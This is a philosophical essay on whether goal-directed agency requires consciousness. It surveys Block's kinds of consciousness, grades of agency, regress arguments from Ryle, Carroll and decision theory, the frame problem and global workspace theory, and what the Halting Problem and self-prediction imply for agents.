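# Is consciousness necessary for goal-directed agency?

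## What does it mean to say that agency needs consciousness?

An agent is a being that can act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity. Agency is goal-directed when it aims at something, as when an animal looks for food or a person crosses town to see a friend. The clearest examples of goal-directed agents are also conscious, and philosophers disagree about whether they have to be. Some hold that nothing could pursue a goal, at least in the full sense, without being conscious. Others hold that experience accompanies the pursuit of goals in people and many animals but isn't required for it. Some arguments that agency needs consciousness start from an endless series, either of choices that each depend on an earlier choice or of reasons that each call for a further reason, and conclude that only something conscious could end it.

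A hungry woman sees an apple on the kitchen table and reaches for it. Her blood sugar has fallen and she feels a pang. She believes the apple is good to eat and wants it. Her arm goes out, and her fingers open to roughly the width of the apple before they touch it. Nobody expects her to be conscious of her blood sugar or of the exact spread of her fingers, but the pang seems to be nothing but a feeling. The hard cases are the belief, the wanting and the decision, which she may or may not notice. If her agency depends on consciousness, then at least one of these steps has to be conscious. Otherwise the reach would not happen or would not count as something she did.

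She probably also has a sense that she is the one moving the arm. The neuroscientist Haggard (2026), in *Sense of Agency*, distinguishes the experience of controlling one's actions from the facts about who did what. In principle, she could have this sense without moving the arm, or move the arm without having it.

### Kinds of consciousness

In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, the philosopher Block (1995) argued that people conflate several different things under the word "consciousness". One of these is phenomenal consciousness, which is felt experience, such as what it is like to feel a pang or see the red of an apple. Block admitted that he could not define it without circularity and could only point to examples.

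Access consciousness is the availability of information across a system for reasoning, report and the control of action. The woman has access to the fact that there is an apple on the table. She can infer from it that she doesn't need to go to the shop, mention it to someone, or act on it. Block gave report the least weight of the three because he wanted to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states.

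Feeling and access usually occur together, but Block described cases in which they might separate. In one, someone deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been roaring outside for some time. On Block's reading, the person experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. Block knew of no actual person with the opposite condition, access without feeling, so he imagined one based on blindsight. People with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex and report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet some of them guess well above chance about what is there when an experimenter makes them choose. Block's imagined "superblindsighter" learns to prompt himself to guess, so that the knowledge that there is an X in the blind area comes into his thoughts without any visual experience of the X.

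Self-representation means that a system has and uses a description of itself. A chimpanzee that sees a painted spot in the mirror and wipes its own forehead seems to have such a description. A laptop that scans its own state also seems to have one, in a limited sense, but hardly anyone thinks the laptop feels anything. Dogs at first treat their reflections as strangers, but Block thought no one should deny that dogs feel pain.

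These distinctions matter because, as Block found, writers throughout the literature confuse access with experience. Blindsight patients do not spontaneously use what they cannot consciously see, and several writers had concluded that the function of consciousness is to make information usable. But the patients lack access as well as (apparently) experience, and access just means that information is usable. Experience may help make information usable, but the patients' failure does not show that it does. The same mistake is easy to make about agency. It is nearly trivial that an agent who reasons about what to do needs access to the information it reasons from, but it is a much stronger claim that the agent must also feel something.

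### Grades of agency

"Agency" has at least as wide a range of meanings. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), a report on whether AI systems might matter morally, notes a broad usage in which anything that senses its surroundings and responds to them is an agent, including a thermostat. At the other extreme, some philosophers reserve the most distinctive kind of agency for beings that can evaluate their own desires. It helps to distinguish five grades of agency, each with a test.

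| Grade | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a set point | A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees. | Push the temperature away from 20. Does the system bring it back? |
| Outcome-sensitive action | A rat presses a lever for food it likes. | Make the food unpleasant, or deliver it whether or not the rat presses. Does the pressing drop off? |
| Planning | The woman fetches a stool to reach an apple on a high shelf. | Set a new task in which an early step pays off only through a later one. Does the agent take the early step? |
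| Intentional action | She takes the apple in order to eat it. | Look for her reason. Did a goal and a belief about how to reach it actually lead to the act? |
| Reflective choice of goals | She is fasting, and rejects her own wish to eat. | Find a desire that the agent has and disowns. Can the disowning change what the agent does? |

Researchers disagree about whether the lowest grade is agency at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes an account on which bacteria are minimal agents because they regulate their exchanges with the environment and sustain themselves through metabolism; a thermostat does neither. *A Matter of Time* (2026) draws a similar line between a machine, whose goal a designer assigns, and an organism, which generates its most basic goal of staying viable. Even an organism is not an agent in that paper's strong sense until it can adjust its behaviour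 in light of what has not happened yet.

From here on, "goal-directed action" means outcome-sensitive action, which is behaviour that depends on what the system represents an action as bringing about and on how it values that outcome. Habitual action, by contrast, can persist when the outcome is no longer wanted. Someone who has taken an apple from the same bowl every afternoon for years may reach for one even after a large lunch, when she does not want it. On an ordinary day the habitual reach and the goal-directed reach look identical, so a test to distinguish them has to change the value of the outcome or its link to the act.

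An agent that plans also represents outcomes that depend on what it does now and later. *Before the Choice* (2026), a paper on how language models represent the future, points out that not every goal-directed response involves such a representation, and that having one is not enough for the full set of beliefs, desires and goals that people associate with intentional agency. A higher grade of agency therefore does not always include all the lower ones, since a spontaneous reach can be intentional with very little planning.

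Intentional action is action done for a reason, under a description the agent would accept. The condition about descriptions comes from the philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. Suppose the woman does not know that the apple was meant for her son's lunchbox. Her reach is then both "getting something to eat" and "taking her son's lunch", but it is intentional only under the first description. The highest grade comes mainly from Harry Frankfurt, who held that persons differ from other agents because they form desires about their desires. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* adds a further level for agents who also ask whether their desires are justified and adopt principles as rules of conduct.

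None of these is the only legitimate meaning of "agency." *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) defends a demanding notion, based on deliberation with a model of the world, but allows that different fields may need different ones. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers have tended to take human intentional action as their paradigm, which makes it hard to say anything positive about simpler forms. We therefore have to specify which grade of agency an argument concerns, because a proof that reflective choice requires experience would not show whether the rat's agency does.

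### Senses of "necessary"

Something can be necessary in several senses. A bachelor is necessarily unmarried because of what the word means. Chemists had to discover that water is H2O, but on the now common view nothing in any possible world could be water without being H2O. The laws of nature make it necessary that no signal travels faster than light, though physicists can describe worlds with other laws. In a still weaker sense, something can be necessary only because of the route evolution happened to take. Vertebrate eyes have a blind spot because their nerve fibres run in front of the retina and have to leave through it. A vertebrate built the usual way must have a blind spot, but sight does not require one, since in an octopus the fibres run behind the retina and there is no blind spot.

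Whatever is true by definition is true in every possible world, and therefore under the actual laws of nature. The reverse inferences fail, so the claim that agency needs consciousness could be true in a weaker sense and false in a stronger one. Block draws a comparison with a hydraulic computer, which stops working without water even though an electrical computer could carry out the same computation without any. Experience might likewise be necessary for human agency but not for agency in general, in which case a person without it could not act normally but some differently built agent could. Block thought too little was known about phenomenal consciousness to judge whether a substitute could perform its function.

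What counts as a counterexample also depends on which sense of "needs" is meant. A philosophical zombie is a being that processes information exactly as a person does but feels nothing. If the idea of a zombie reaching for an apple is coherent, then reaching for an apple does not require experience by definition, but the laws of nature may still rule zombies out. A real agent with no experience would refute the claim about laws and both of the stronger claims, but not a claim about how animals on Earth came to pursue goals. Veit (2025) makes a claim of this historical kind in *On the evolution science and metaphysics of consciousness*, arguing that animals with many competing needs evolved feelings of good and bad as a common currency for weighing them.

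There is also a difference between needing consciousness to have the capacity to act and needing it each time that capacity is exercised. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, points out that earlier writers who deny a need for consciousness have mostly denied that it is needed for each exercise. A driver may not be aware of every press of the brake pedal, for example, but is still a conscious being. Such examples are compatible with the view that only conscious beings can be agents.

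### Who holds what

In *Against Unconscious Volition*, Bayne (2024) defends one of the clearest claims of necessity, that volitions must be conscious. He takes a volition to be the mental event that starts and guides a movement on the agent's own behalf, and he holds that volitions belong to the person, not to some subsystem of the brain. To belong to the person, a mental event must be able to contribute to the central coordination of judgements, intentions and desires, and Bayne holds that only phenomenally conscious representations can do that. His view still allows for unconscious goal-directedness of a lower grade. In anarchic hand syndrome, which can follow damage to the fibres that connect the two halves of the brain, a patient's hand may lift a cup of tea that the patient knows is too hot to drink. Bayne accepts that the movement has a goal but denies that it involves a volition, because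 it isn't guided by what the patient believes and intends.

Bayne counts John Searle, Carl Ginet and Kent Bach as broadly agreeing with him. Alfred Mele and David Rosenthal disagree, holding that volitions can occur with or without consciousness. Davidson's position was also more permissive than Bayne's. He thought that a cook who adds spice to a stew to improve the taste acts intentionally, so long as the cook would have reasoned from the relevant attitudes had he been aware of them.

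Semler argues that even moral agency, the capacity to act for moral reasons and be responsible for doing so, does not require phenomenal consciousness. Someone who believes that Switzerland is a country packs a passport for a trip to Zurich, and the belief guides that action without there being anything it is like to hold it. Semler argues that some desires and intentions work in the same way, but takes access consciousness to be clearly necessary for moral agency. By contrast, Kenneth Himma holds that deliberation and understanding require consciousness, and Carissa Véliz holds that algorithms are "moral zombies", unable to respond to reasons because they cannot feel. Christian List and Philip Pettit treat companies as moral agents without supposing that a company has experiences of its own, although its members do.

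At the reflective grade of agency, Mogensen argues in *Once More Without Feeling* that an agent could be autonomous without being a welfare subject, a being whose life can go well or badly for it. This differs slightly from the claim that an autonomous agent could lack all experience, though Mogensen goes on to discuss what it implies about consciousness and moral standing.

### The form of a regress argument

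Bayne's case rests on what sort of state can guide a whole person. A regress argument takes a different road to a similar conclusion, and its general form is this:

1. To act on a goal, an agent must first take some step towards it, such as choosing the action, representing it, proving that it serves the goal, or finding a reason to care.
2. Unless something of another kind intervenes, that step requires a prior step of the same kind.
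3. So, unless something of another kind intervenes, every step has another before it, without end.
4. An agent that had to get through such a series first would never act.
5. Agents do act.
6. So in every agent that acts, something ends the series without needing a further step of the same kind. (Call it the regress stopper.)
7. Only a conscious state can be the regress stopper.
8. So every agent that acts has a conscious state.

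In one version of the regress argument, each step is a proof, and the argument draws on theorems about what formal systems cannot prove. In another, each step answers the question "why pursue this?", and the answers end in felt value. The essay *The Motivational Regress* makes this second argument, but only for brains that share our evolutionary history.

The argument is valid, and it depends mainly on steps 4 and 7. Step 4 is the claim that the series is vicious. Many infinite series are harmless. If an apple is ripe, then it is true that it is ripe, true that this is true, and so on for ever, but the apple's ripeness does not depend on any of these further truths. A series of choices or proofs blocks action only if each member has to be finished before the next can begin, and a defender of the argument has to show that agents work this way.

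Step 7 is the claim that only consciousness could end the series. Reflexes, built-in preferences and time limits also end processes, and they are not obviously conscious. The defender has to show either that none of them could end this series or that whatever ends it is felt by virtue of doing so. If the argument for step 7 supports only a need for access or self-representation, then step 8 is a conclusion only about those, and the woman at the kitchen table might reach for her apple without feeling hungry.

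## Why might choosing an action lead to an infinite regress?

Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have come across regresses in which each step towards an action seems to need an earlier one. Most of them were studying something other than consciousness, such as skill or the resources that calculation requires, and few had in mind the claim that only a conscious state can stop such a regress. Their solutions are therefore a fair test of that claim.

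### Considering a rule before acting

The philosopher Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, argued that actions cannot in general get their intelligence from prior thinking. His opponent, whom he called the intellectualist, holds that an action is intelligent only because the agent first considers a proposition about how to act, such as a rule or a maxim. But people can consider rules well or badly. A chess player may recall the wrong maxim, or recall the right one and fail to see how it applies. On the intellectualist's view, considering a maxim intelligently would therefore require an earlier intelligent act of considering, which would require another before it, and so on without end, so no intelligent act could ever begin.

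Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, illustrates the regress with an instruction manual. Following the manual takes skill, since the reader has to know what a screwdriver is and how to use one. If every skilled performance needed instructions, following the manual would require a second manual, following that one would require a third, and so on.

Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, objects to the form this argument takes in Ryle's later book *The Concept of Mind* (1949). An infinite series can be harmless, as with the truths about the ripe apple. In game theory, the rules of a game are common knowledge if every player knows them, every player knows that every player knows them, and so on without end, and nobody rejects common knowledge because the series is infinite. Mongin suggests asking whether the series converges, which in the simplest case means that the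 answer stays the same from some level upwards.

An infinite series can be harmless, as in common knowledge, but the intellectualist's series differs because each act of considering has to get its intelligence from the one before. Similarly, if nobody in a community has money, adding more lenders does not help, even infinitely many, and neither does speeding up the loans. So the series is vicious if the intellectualist's premise is true, which is why Ryle rejected the premise.

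Ryle's alternative was know-how, an ability shown in action rather than a stock of truths. A good player could teach a bad one every maxim she knows, and he might recite them correctly and still play badly. She follows the maxims without thinking of them. Ryle distinguished know-how from blind habit. A recruit drilled to slope arms does it automatically, whereas one who has learned to read maps can notice and correct his own mistakes. Know-how keeps the regress from starting, because a skilled act does not need a prior act of considering what to do.

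Know-how is a disposition rather than an experience, so a chess player still knows how to play when she is asleep. She is presumably conscious during a game, and the regress argument doesn't show that she could play without being conscious. But it does show that making the prior act conscious would not stop the regress, because someone can be vividly conscious of a maxim and still apply it stupidly. Some philosophers had used volitions, or acts of will, to connect thought with movement. In reply, Ryle asked whether acts of will are themselves voluntary. If they are, each seems to need another act of will before it, whether or not we are conscious of them.

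Defenders of intellectualism now tend to keep the claim that knowledge of truths guides skilled action, but drop the requirement that the agent consider those truths first. Jason Stanley holds that such knowledge can inform behaviour without deliberation, and John Bengson and Marc Moffett suggest that something may trigger a state of knowledge appropriately without doing so intelligently. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, Julia Tanney replies that this leaves the success of the performance unexplained, although the knowledge was meant to explain it. That may be a serious objection to intellectualism as a theory of skill, but it makes little difference here, because on both views the regress ends in something that does not have to be a conscious event.

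### Premises that never yield an act

Suppose the woman in the kitchen accepts that she wants something to eat and that the apple would do. It isn't obvious how accepting these two things could get her arm to move. In 1895 Lewis Carroll published *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a comic dialogue about a similar gap in geometry. Achilles writes down two premises:

- (A) If two lengths both match a third, they match each other.
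- (B) Two sides of this triangle both match a third length.

The conclusion, Z, is that the two sides are equal. The Tortoise accepts premises A and B but not Z, and invites Achilles to force him to accept it. Achilles asks him to grant a further premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then adds D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and the Tortoise responds the same way. Some months later, Achilles has nearly filled his notebook with these steps, and the Tortoise says there are several million more to come.

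Carroll contrasts this with Zeno's puzzle about a race-course, which a runner can finish because the infinitely many distances keep shrinking. The Tortoise describes a course on which each distance is longer than the last, and the premises do get longer, because each has to mention all those before it. The bigger problem is that even if Achilles could write out the whole infinite list, the Tortoise could accept every premise on it and still ask why he should therefore accept Z, because no list of premises includes the step from the premises to the conclusion.

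Ryle retold the story with a dull pupil in place of the Tortoise. He argued that knowing a rule of inference is being able to move from some facts to others, not just having one more fact. He also saw that action adds a second gap, between accepting a conclusion and acting on it. He admitted that, while filling and lighting his pipe, he often persuaded himself to smoke less. Likewise, the woman could accept that she ought to eat the apple, and that if she ought to eat it then she ought to reach for it, yet stay sitting there without reaching.

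If a computer has A and B in memory, storing "if A and B, then Z" as another line of data won't make it add Z. A programmer has to write the rule into the instructions that the machine carries out. In a person, the counterpart of such an instruction is a disposition to infer or act on the basis of what she accepts. This disposition can end the regress because it is not a premise, so she doesn't have to accept it before it can work. The regress is vicious only for a reasoner who insists on turning every such disposition into a premise first.

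Ending the regress with a disposition to infer may seem too easy, since bad dispositions end it too. A gambler who has seen five reds in a row may be disposed to infer that black is due, and his disposition ends the series just as quickly as a logician's would. One could say that the logician differs because she consciously sees that her conclusion follows. Perhaps she does, but it probably seems to the gambler that his conclusion follows too. And if she sees that Z must be true if A and B are, she has only become aware of C. The Tortoise was also aware of C and still did not infer Z. Being conscious of the rule is therefore not enough to get anyone from premises to action. This leaves open what makes one disposition better than another, a question that also underlies the regress of reasons to care.

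### Deciding how to decide

The statistician Leonard Savage imagined someone who has to bet on a remote digit of pi. She can in principle calculate the digit, but the calculation may cost more than the prize is worth. She could sensibly decide first whether to calculate, but that decision takes thought too, and she might wonder how much thought to give it. Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, generalizes the problem: people make every decision in some way, and choosing how to make it is a further decision. In daily life they stop at some finite level, and Lin asks what makes it rational to stop there.

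Whether the series leaves time to act depends partly on arithmetic. Say that choosing an action takes one minute, and that each higher level takes a tenth as long as the level below it. The total in minutes is

S = 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + …

Multiplying by ten gives 10S = 10 + S, so S = 10/9, or about 1.11 minutes. Some people object that nobody could get through infinitely many levels, and Mongin similarly replies that the levels might take less and less time.

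A real brain could not do this, because the sixth level would have to take 0.6 milliseconds, which is less than a single nerve impulse usually lasts. Faster thinking would also not solve the problem of order. If the agent cannot start on one level until the level above has settled how to go about it, the series has a last decision but no first one, so she has nowhere to begin even if the whole series would fit into 1.11 minutes.

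If every level takes a full minute, an infinite series of levels would never end. The agent then needs a cut-off rule, such as "go up no more than three levels" or "when the bell rings, take the best option so far". The first rule also solves the problem of order, because she can begin at the third level and follow a fixed routine there. If she had to deliberate about which rule to use, she would be back in the series. But she may have the rule from habit, upbringing or evolution without having chosen it, or something outside her may impose it, as a chess clock does on both players.

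Even with unlimited time, the advice might never stop changing from one level to the next. Mongin shows this with a model of a firm, adapted from a more abstract one that he and Bernard Walliser published in 1988. In a version with invented numbers, the firm does best to make 100 units when wages are low and 60 when they are high. It has to pay programmers to work this out, and a rule with more distinct answers costs more to program.

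1. Ignoring the programmers' pay, the best rule is "100 if wages are low, 60 if they are high".
2. Now include their pay. When wages are low, the simpler rule "always 100" gives the same output for less money, and when wages are high "always 60" does. So the second level recommends "always 100" if wages are low and "always 60" if they are high.
3. But this recommendation also contains two different answers, so it costs more than a recommendation with only one. The third level therefore rejects it, and the fourth rejects the third level's advice for the same reason.

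The series never converges, and Mongin concludes that optimising can be irrational, because an agent who also optimises her way of optimising has to keep changing her method. He does not conclude that the firm could not act. If all the one-answer rules cost the same, the firm makes 100 units on a low-wage day whichever level it consults, and only the method keeps changing. A firm could also optimise up to some level and automatically keep the same rule from there on. That series converges, though Mongin concedes that such a routine might be very inefficient.

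Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, asks whether the hierarchy could reach a level above which further levels add nothing. In his example, an agent can take either $100 or an amount that is $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. She understands the terms but doesn't know whether the number is prime. She could also try to test it on a calculator, but she is uncertain how long the test would take and whether the calculator can handle it. This uncertainty gives her further options, such as buying a book of algorithms. Let D₀ be the original two actions, D₁ those actions plus every procedure for resolving her uncertainty about them, D₂ the set that also includes procedures for resolving her uncertainty about D₁, and so on. A fixed point is a set of options D that already contains every available way of resolving the agent's uncertainty about the options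 in D.

Lipman proved that there is always a fixed point, provided that no single computation can draw on too many levels at once. The finite levels D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on are usually not enough to reach it. An agent could plan to look into one question from the first level, then one from the second, and so on without end. This plan draws on every finite level, so it belongs to none of them and counts as a new option even after they are all in place. The construction has to continue with a level that comes after all the finite ones, then another after that, and on through the transfinite ordinals. Because there is a limit to how many branches a procedure can have, no procedure can draw on levels all the way up a long enough hierarchy, and no new options appear.

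An agent who had to work through this hierarchy before taking the $100 would be worse off than Achilles. But Lipman is explicit that the economist works through it, to find a complete description of the agent's options, while the agent just takes the option that looks best to her, which may not be the best. No procedure can resolve the agent's uncertainty about that procedure itself, so she always acts with some uncertainty. The result casts doubt on step 4 of the regress argument, because it shows that a series can be part of the description of a choice without being a series of tasks the agent has to finish.

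The proof does not show how to construct the fixed point, and it takes the agent's perception of her options as given. "Perception" here means a utility function defined over options and possible states of the world, which a system could have without feeling anything, although in people a gut feeling may well play this role. Lipman also assumes that agents choose whatever they perceive as best, on the grounds that nothing else could explain their choices. A man who lights his pipe while agreeing that he should smoke less might be a counterexample. Even if he isn't, moving from "this looks best" to taking the option is the same step that the Tortoise would not grant Achilles, and it too seems to require a disposition to act.

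### Working out what is relevant

The frame problem began as a technical difficulty in artificial intelligence in 1969, when John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe the effects of actions in mathematical logic. A program that reasons this way needs an explicit statement that painting an object does not change its shape, and similar statements for everything else the action leaves unchanged. According to *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem* (Shanahan and Baars, 2005), researchers more or less solved that problem in the 1990s. Philosophers had meanwhile given the name to the broader question of how a thinker can apply the relevant part of its knowledge to a problem without first checking everything it knows.

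Daniel Dennett illustrated the broader problem with three imaginary robots. Each has to fetch an object from a room where a time bomb is about to go off, and both the object and the bomb are on a wagon. The first robot knows the bomb is on the wagon, but pulls the wagon out without inferring that the bomb will come too. The second tries to work out all the consequences of an action before acting, and the bomb explodes while it is still proving how many times the wheels will turn. The third can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but the bomb explodes while it is listing thousands of irrelevant ones to ignore. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

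The third robot can't ignore a consequence until it has considered it and judged it irrelevant. It could eventually check all its stored beliefs, because there are finitely many, but even one belief has infinitely many logical consequences, so a robot that must finish checking before it moves will never move. Shanahan and Baars think that no sensible engineer would build such a robot, and that Fodor and others have concluded too much from its failure. A large number of stored beliefs need not be an obstacle. A computer can find an item in a sorted tree of a billion entries in about thirty comparisons, because each comparison rules out half of what remains. This doesn't help much if the relevant fact has to be inferred from other beliefs, but people often miss facts like that too.

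Shanahan and Baars suggest another method, because brains do not store beliefs in sorted trees. It comes from global workspace theory, an account of the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. Many specialist processes run at the same time, each with a narrow job. One way to implement the idea is for each specialist to give a number to the relevance of its own information to the current situation. The specialist with the highest number wins access to a shared workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts the winning information to all the others, and their responses feed into the next round. Someone can see an elephant in an inkblot without working through a list of possibilities, such as a face or a butterfly, because a process that constantly checks for elephant shapes responds strongly and wins. In Dennett's room, a specialist that tracks what is resting on what could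 respond to the plan of pulling the wagon. If no specialist put forward the colour of the walls, the robot would never have to dismiss it.

Shanahan and Baars find support in computer models of analogy, where the relevant comparison may come from anywhere in memory. One model, MAC/FAC, makes a quick, crude comparison with every stored case at once, then carefully examines only the best few. With enough parallel hardware, adding more cases doesn't make the search take longer.

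Each specialist has to score its own relevance. If it had to survey everything the agent knows to do so, the frame problem would recur inside each specialist. A detector for elephant shapes avoids this because it only compares a shape with its template. It may score itself too highly and lead the agent to a poor choice, but the agent will still act. Shanahan and Baars say more about how relevant information arrives than about when to stop looking for it, so a robot built on their plan would presumably still need a threshold or a deadline for acting on the current winner.

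This proposal is the most promising of the four for anyone who thinks a regress stopper must be conscious, because on global workspace theory the broadcast information is the information we process consciously. One brain-imaging experiment supports this connection. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues showed people words that a second image masked from awareness, and these words activated only the brain's visual word areas. When people saw the same words consciously, the activity spread widely through the parietal and prefrontal cortex. Shanahan and Baars also cite studies of people in deep unconscious states, such as general anaesthesia, in whom sounds and touches produce only local responses.

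But these results fit access consciousness at least as well as felt experience. Researchers generally rely on people's reports to tell conscious trials from unconscious ones, and being available for report is part of what access means. In a separate paper, Shanahan (2005) treats the capacity for access consciousness, in Block's sense, as roughly equivalent to having a global workspace. The sorting procedure needs scores, a competition and a broadcast, and its description doesn't mention feeling either. It also doesn't need an inner watcher to view the broadcast. If a watcher had to decide what to do about the broadcast, that watcher would need another watcher, and so on.

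The architecture is also older than its use as a theory of consciousness. In 1962, Allen Newell proposed a "blackboard" where separate routines in a problem-solving program could share their results. Baars (2005) recounts in *Global workspace theory of consciousness* that the empirical connection with consciousness came after Newell's work. AI researchers built blackboard systems in the 1980s, but hardly anyone believes that those early programs felt anything.

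One could insist that they had a little consciousness, because consciousness just is wide broadcast. Closer To Truth's *Baars's and Dehaene's Global Workspace Theory* summarises the theory in roughly those terms. Every agent that used a broadcast to settle what is relevant would then be conscious, but this would not show that every agent is conscious, because some may settle it without a broadcast. Shanahan and Baars acknowledge that other parallel designs would suit MAC/FAC just as well. They suggest only tentatively that consciousness accompanies the brain's way of solving the frame problem, which would make it necessary at most for agents built like us.

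All four regresses support step 6 of the argument, because an agent who acts must have something that ends the series or keeps it from starting, but they do not support step 7. Know-how, a disposition to infer, a cut-off rule and a competition between specialists can each do this, and none of them has to be a conscious state, even if people often feel something while these operate. Someone who wants to defend step 7 therefore needs a series that nothing like these could end. Mathematical logic is a natural place to look for one, since it contains proofs that no program can settle certain questions, however long it runs.

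## What do the Halting Problem and Löb's theorem say about an agent that reasons about itself?

The best known of these proofs concerns whether a program will ever stop. A program that counts up from 2 until it finds a number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors stops at 6, because 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. A program that looks for positive whole numbers a, b and c such that a³ + b³ = c³ will run forever, because there are none. Nobody could learn that it will never stop just by watching it, since after a billion failures the next attempt might still succeed. The Halting Problem is the task of deciding, for every program and input, whether the program will finish.

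### The proof

No program can do this. The proof relies on the fact that a program is a piece of text, so one program can take another program, or even itself, as its input. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual version, which goes like this:

1. Suppose a program H solves the Halting Problem. Given any program and any input, H always gives a correct answer about whether the program would halt on that input.
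2. Use H to build another program, Q. Given any program P, Q uses H to find out whether P would halt if its input were its own text.
3. If H answers yes, Q goes into an endless loop. If H answers no, Q halts at once.
4. Now give Q its own text. If Q halts, H must have answered that it doesn't. If Q never halts, H must have answered that it does.
5. Either way H is wrong about Q, so no program can be what H was supposed to be.

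Stephen Kleene published this self-referential proof in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958, though textbooks often credit the proof to Alan Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" does not appear in that paper. Turing's machines print the digits of a number and are meant to run forever, and he proved that no machine can determine which ones will keep printing digits without end. Hamkins and Nenu still think Turing deserves qualified credit, because he also proved that no machine can determine whether a program will ever print a given symbol, and that problem is easy to translate into the Halting Problem.

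The theorem rules out a program that can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. It doesn't rule out one that is right about most programs, or one that never makes a mistake but sometimes answers "don't know". It also doesn't rule out a correct answer for any single program. For example, a program that only prints "never halts" is right about the program that searches for cubes.

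### An agent that defies a prediction

The same argument works with a person in place of Q. Suppose a machine displays whether a woman will take an apple or a pear, and she has resolved to take whichever fruit it doesn't display. The machine cannot display a correct prediction, however much information it has about her brain. This is true even if the machine is inside her head. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Hamkins and Nenu quote, thinks the proof formalises an old argument that perfect introspection is impossible, because anyone who had it could find out what she was going to do in ten seconds and then do something else.

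The woman gets a piece of fruit whatever the display shows, so her contrariness keeps the predictor from being right but doesn't stop her from acting. She would be stuck only if the display stayed blank and she kept waiting for a prediction. An agent that needed a prediction of its own choice before choosing might therefore never choose, but the proof gives no reason to think that agents need one.

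The contradiction also depends on her seeing the prediction before she chooses and then defying it. If the machine seals its prediction in an envelope until she has chosen, it can be right every time, because she can't defy a prediction she hasn't seen. And if she always takes whatever the display shows, either prediction will come true.

*Self-referential basis of undecidable dynamics* (Prokopenko, Harré and colleagues, 2017) traces undecidability to three ingredients: programs that can also serve as data, a potentially infinite computing medium, and negation. The woman supplies the negation by doing the opposite, and the machine's description of her is the data. But neither she nor the machine has unlimited memory. A machine with ten bits of memory and no further input has only 1,024 possible states. If it is still running after 1,024 steps, it has been in some state twice and will repeat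 itself forever. A bigger machine can count the steps to decide whether the small one halts. The theorem in its strict form therefore doesn't apply to any agent with a finite brain. The kitchen argument does, since it needs only a choice between two pieces of fruit, but it doesn't rule out a bigger machine that predicts her choice correctly without telling her.

### Lloyd's deciders

The physicist Seth Lloyd thinks that results like these explain why people feel free. *A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) considers "deciders", systems that take in the information needed for a decision, process it and give an answer, here yes or no. Lloyd assumes that a computer could in principle simulate the physical laws that govern deciders. If so, the Halting Problem implies that no general method can tell, for every decider and question, whether the decider will reach an answer and what the answer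 will be. This holds even if the deciders are completely deterministic.

Lloyd recognises that real deciders have deadlines. If a dog has not decided to flee by a certain moment, it has to fight. Once silence at the deadline counts as "no", anyone can find out what a decider will answer by running a copy of it until the deadline. So Lloyd asks whether some quicker method would work for all deciders. Number the deciders and the questions, and suppose that the first few answers are these:

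| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Decider 2 | yes | **no** | yes |
| Decider 3 | no | no | **yes** |

Reversing the answers on the diagonal gives "no, yes, no". A decider that gave these reversed answers would disagree with decider 1 about question 1, with decider 2 about question 2, and so on, for a list of any length. So if the list contains every decider that meets the deadline, no decider that meets the deadline gives the reversed answers. But if a general method could fill in the table by the deadline, we could easily build such a decider by using the method to look up each diagonal answer and then giving the opposite. Any general method for predicting deciders must therefore sometimes take longer than the deciders themselves. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, whose technique Lloyd borrows, showed that a slower program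 can work out the reversed answers in roughly the square of the time allowed.

The same reasoning applies when a decider tries to predict itself. Even if the past fixes what she will decide, she cannot in general find out without going through the decision or something at least as laborious. Lloyd takes this to be the source of our impression that our decisions are open. He proposes a test in which a system asks itself four questions:

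- Am I a decider?
- Do I decide by a process that a computer could simulate?
- Can I model my own behaviour and that of other deciders, at least in part?
- Can I predict my own decisions?

A system that honestly answers yes to the first three questions and no to the last is likely to believe that it has free will. A thermostat fails because it can't model anything. Lloyd thinks a phone's operating system seems to meet the criteria, since it allocates memory and processing time to itself as well as to other programs. He adds that meeting the criteria does not imply consciousness. The operating system only needs to represent itself well enough to manage its own resources.

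The theorem explains less about ordinary choices than Lloyd suggests, because it concerns methods that work for every decider. For years he and his wife had lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife always knew he would. The theorem doesn't rule out her prediction, because her method only had to work for one man and one menu. Lloyd could have predicted his order just as quickly by remembering his previous lunches, so the theorem can't explain why the choice seemed open to him. Being unable to predict oneself is also not enough for a feeling of freedom, since people rarely know when they will next sneeze but don't feel that they sneeze freely.

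### Freedom and autonomy as undecidability

Lloyd uses undecidability to explain a belief about freedom, while Baek (2018), in *How to Solve Moral Conundrums with Computability Theory*, equates it with freedom itself. The paper is mainly about population ethics, the part of ethics that deals with creating people, and it starts from the claim that whatever makes the Halting Problem unsolvable also gives people free will. On this view, a free action is the execution of an uncomputable function, one that no program can compute. Baek argues for the connection by comparing human reflection to a program taking its own text as input. A cat that sees a rat just chases it, but a person who sees a doughnut can step back and examine the urge to eat it.

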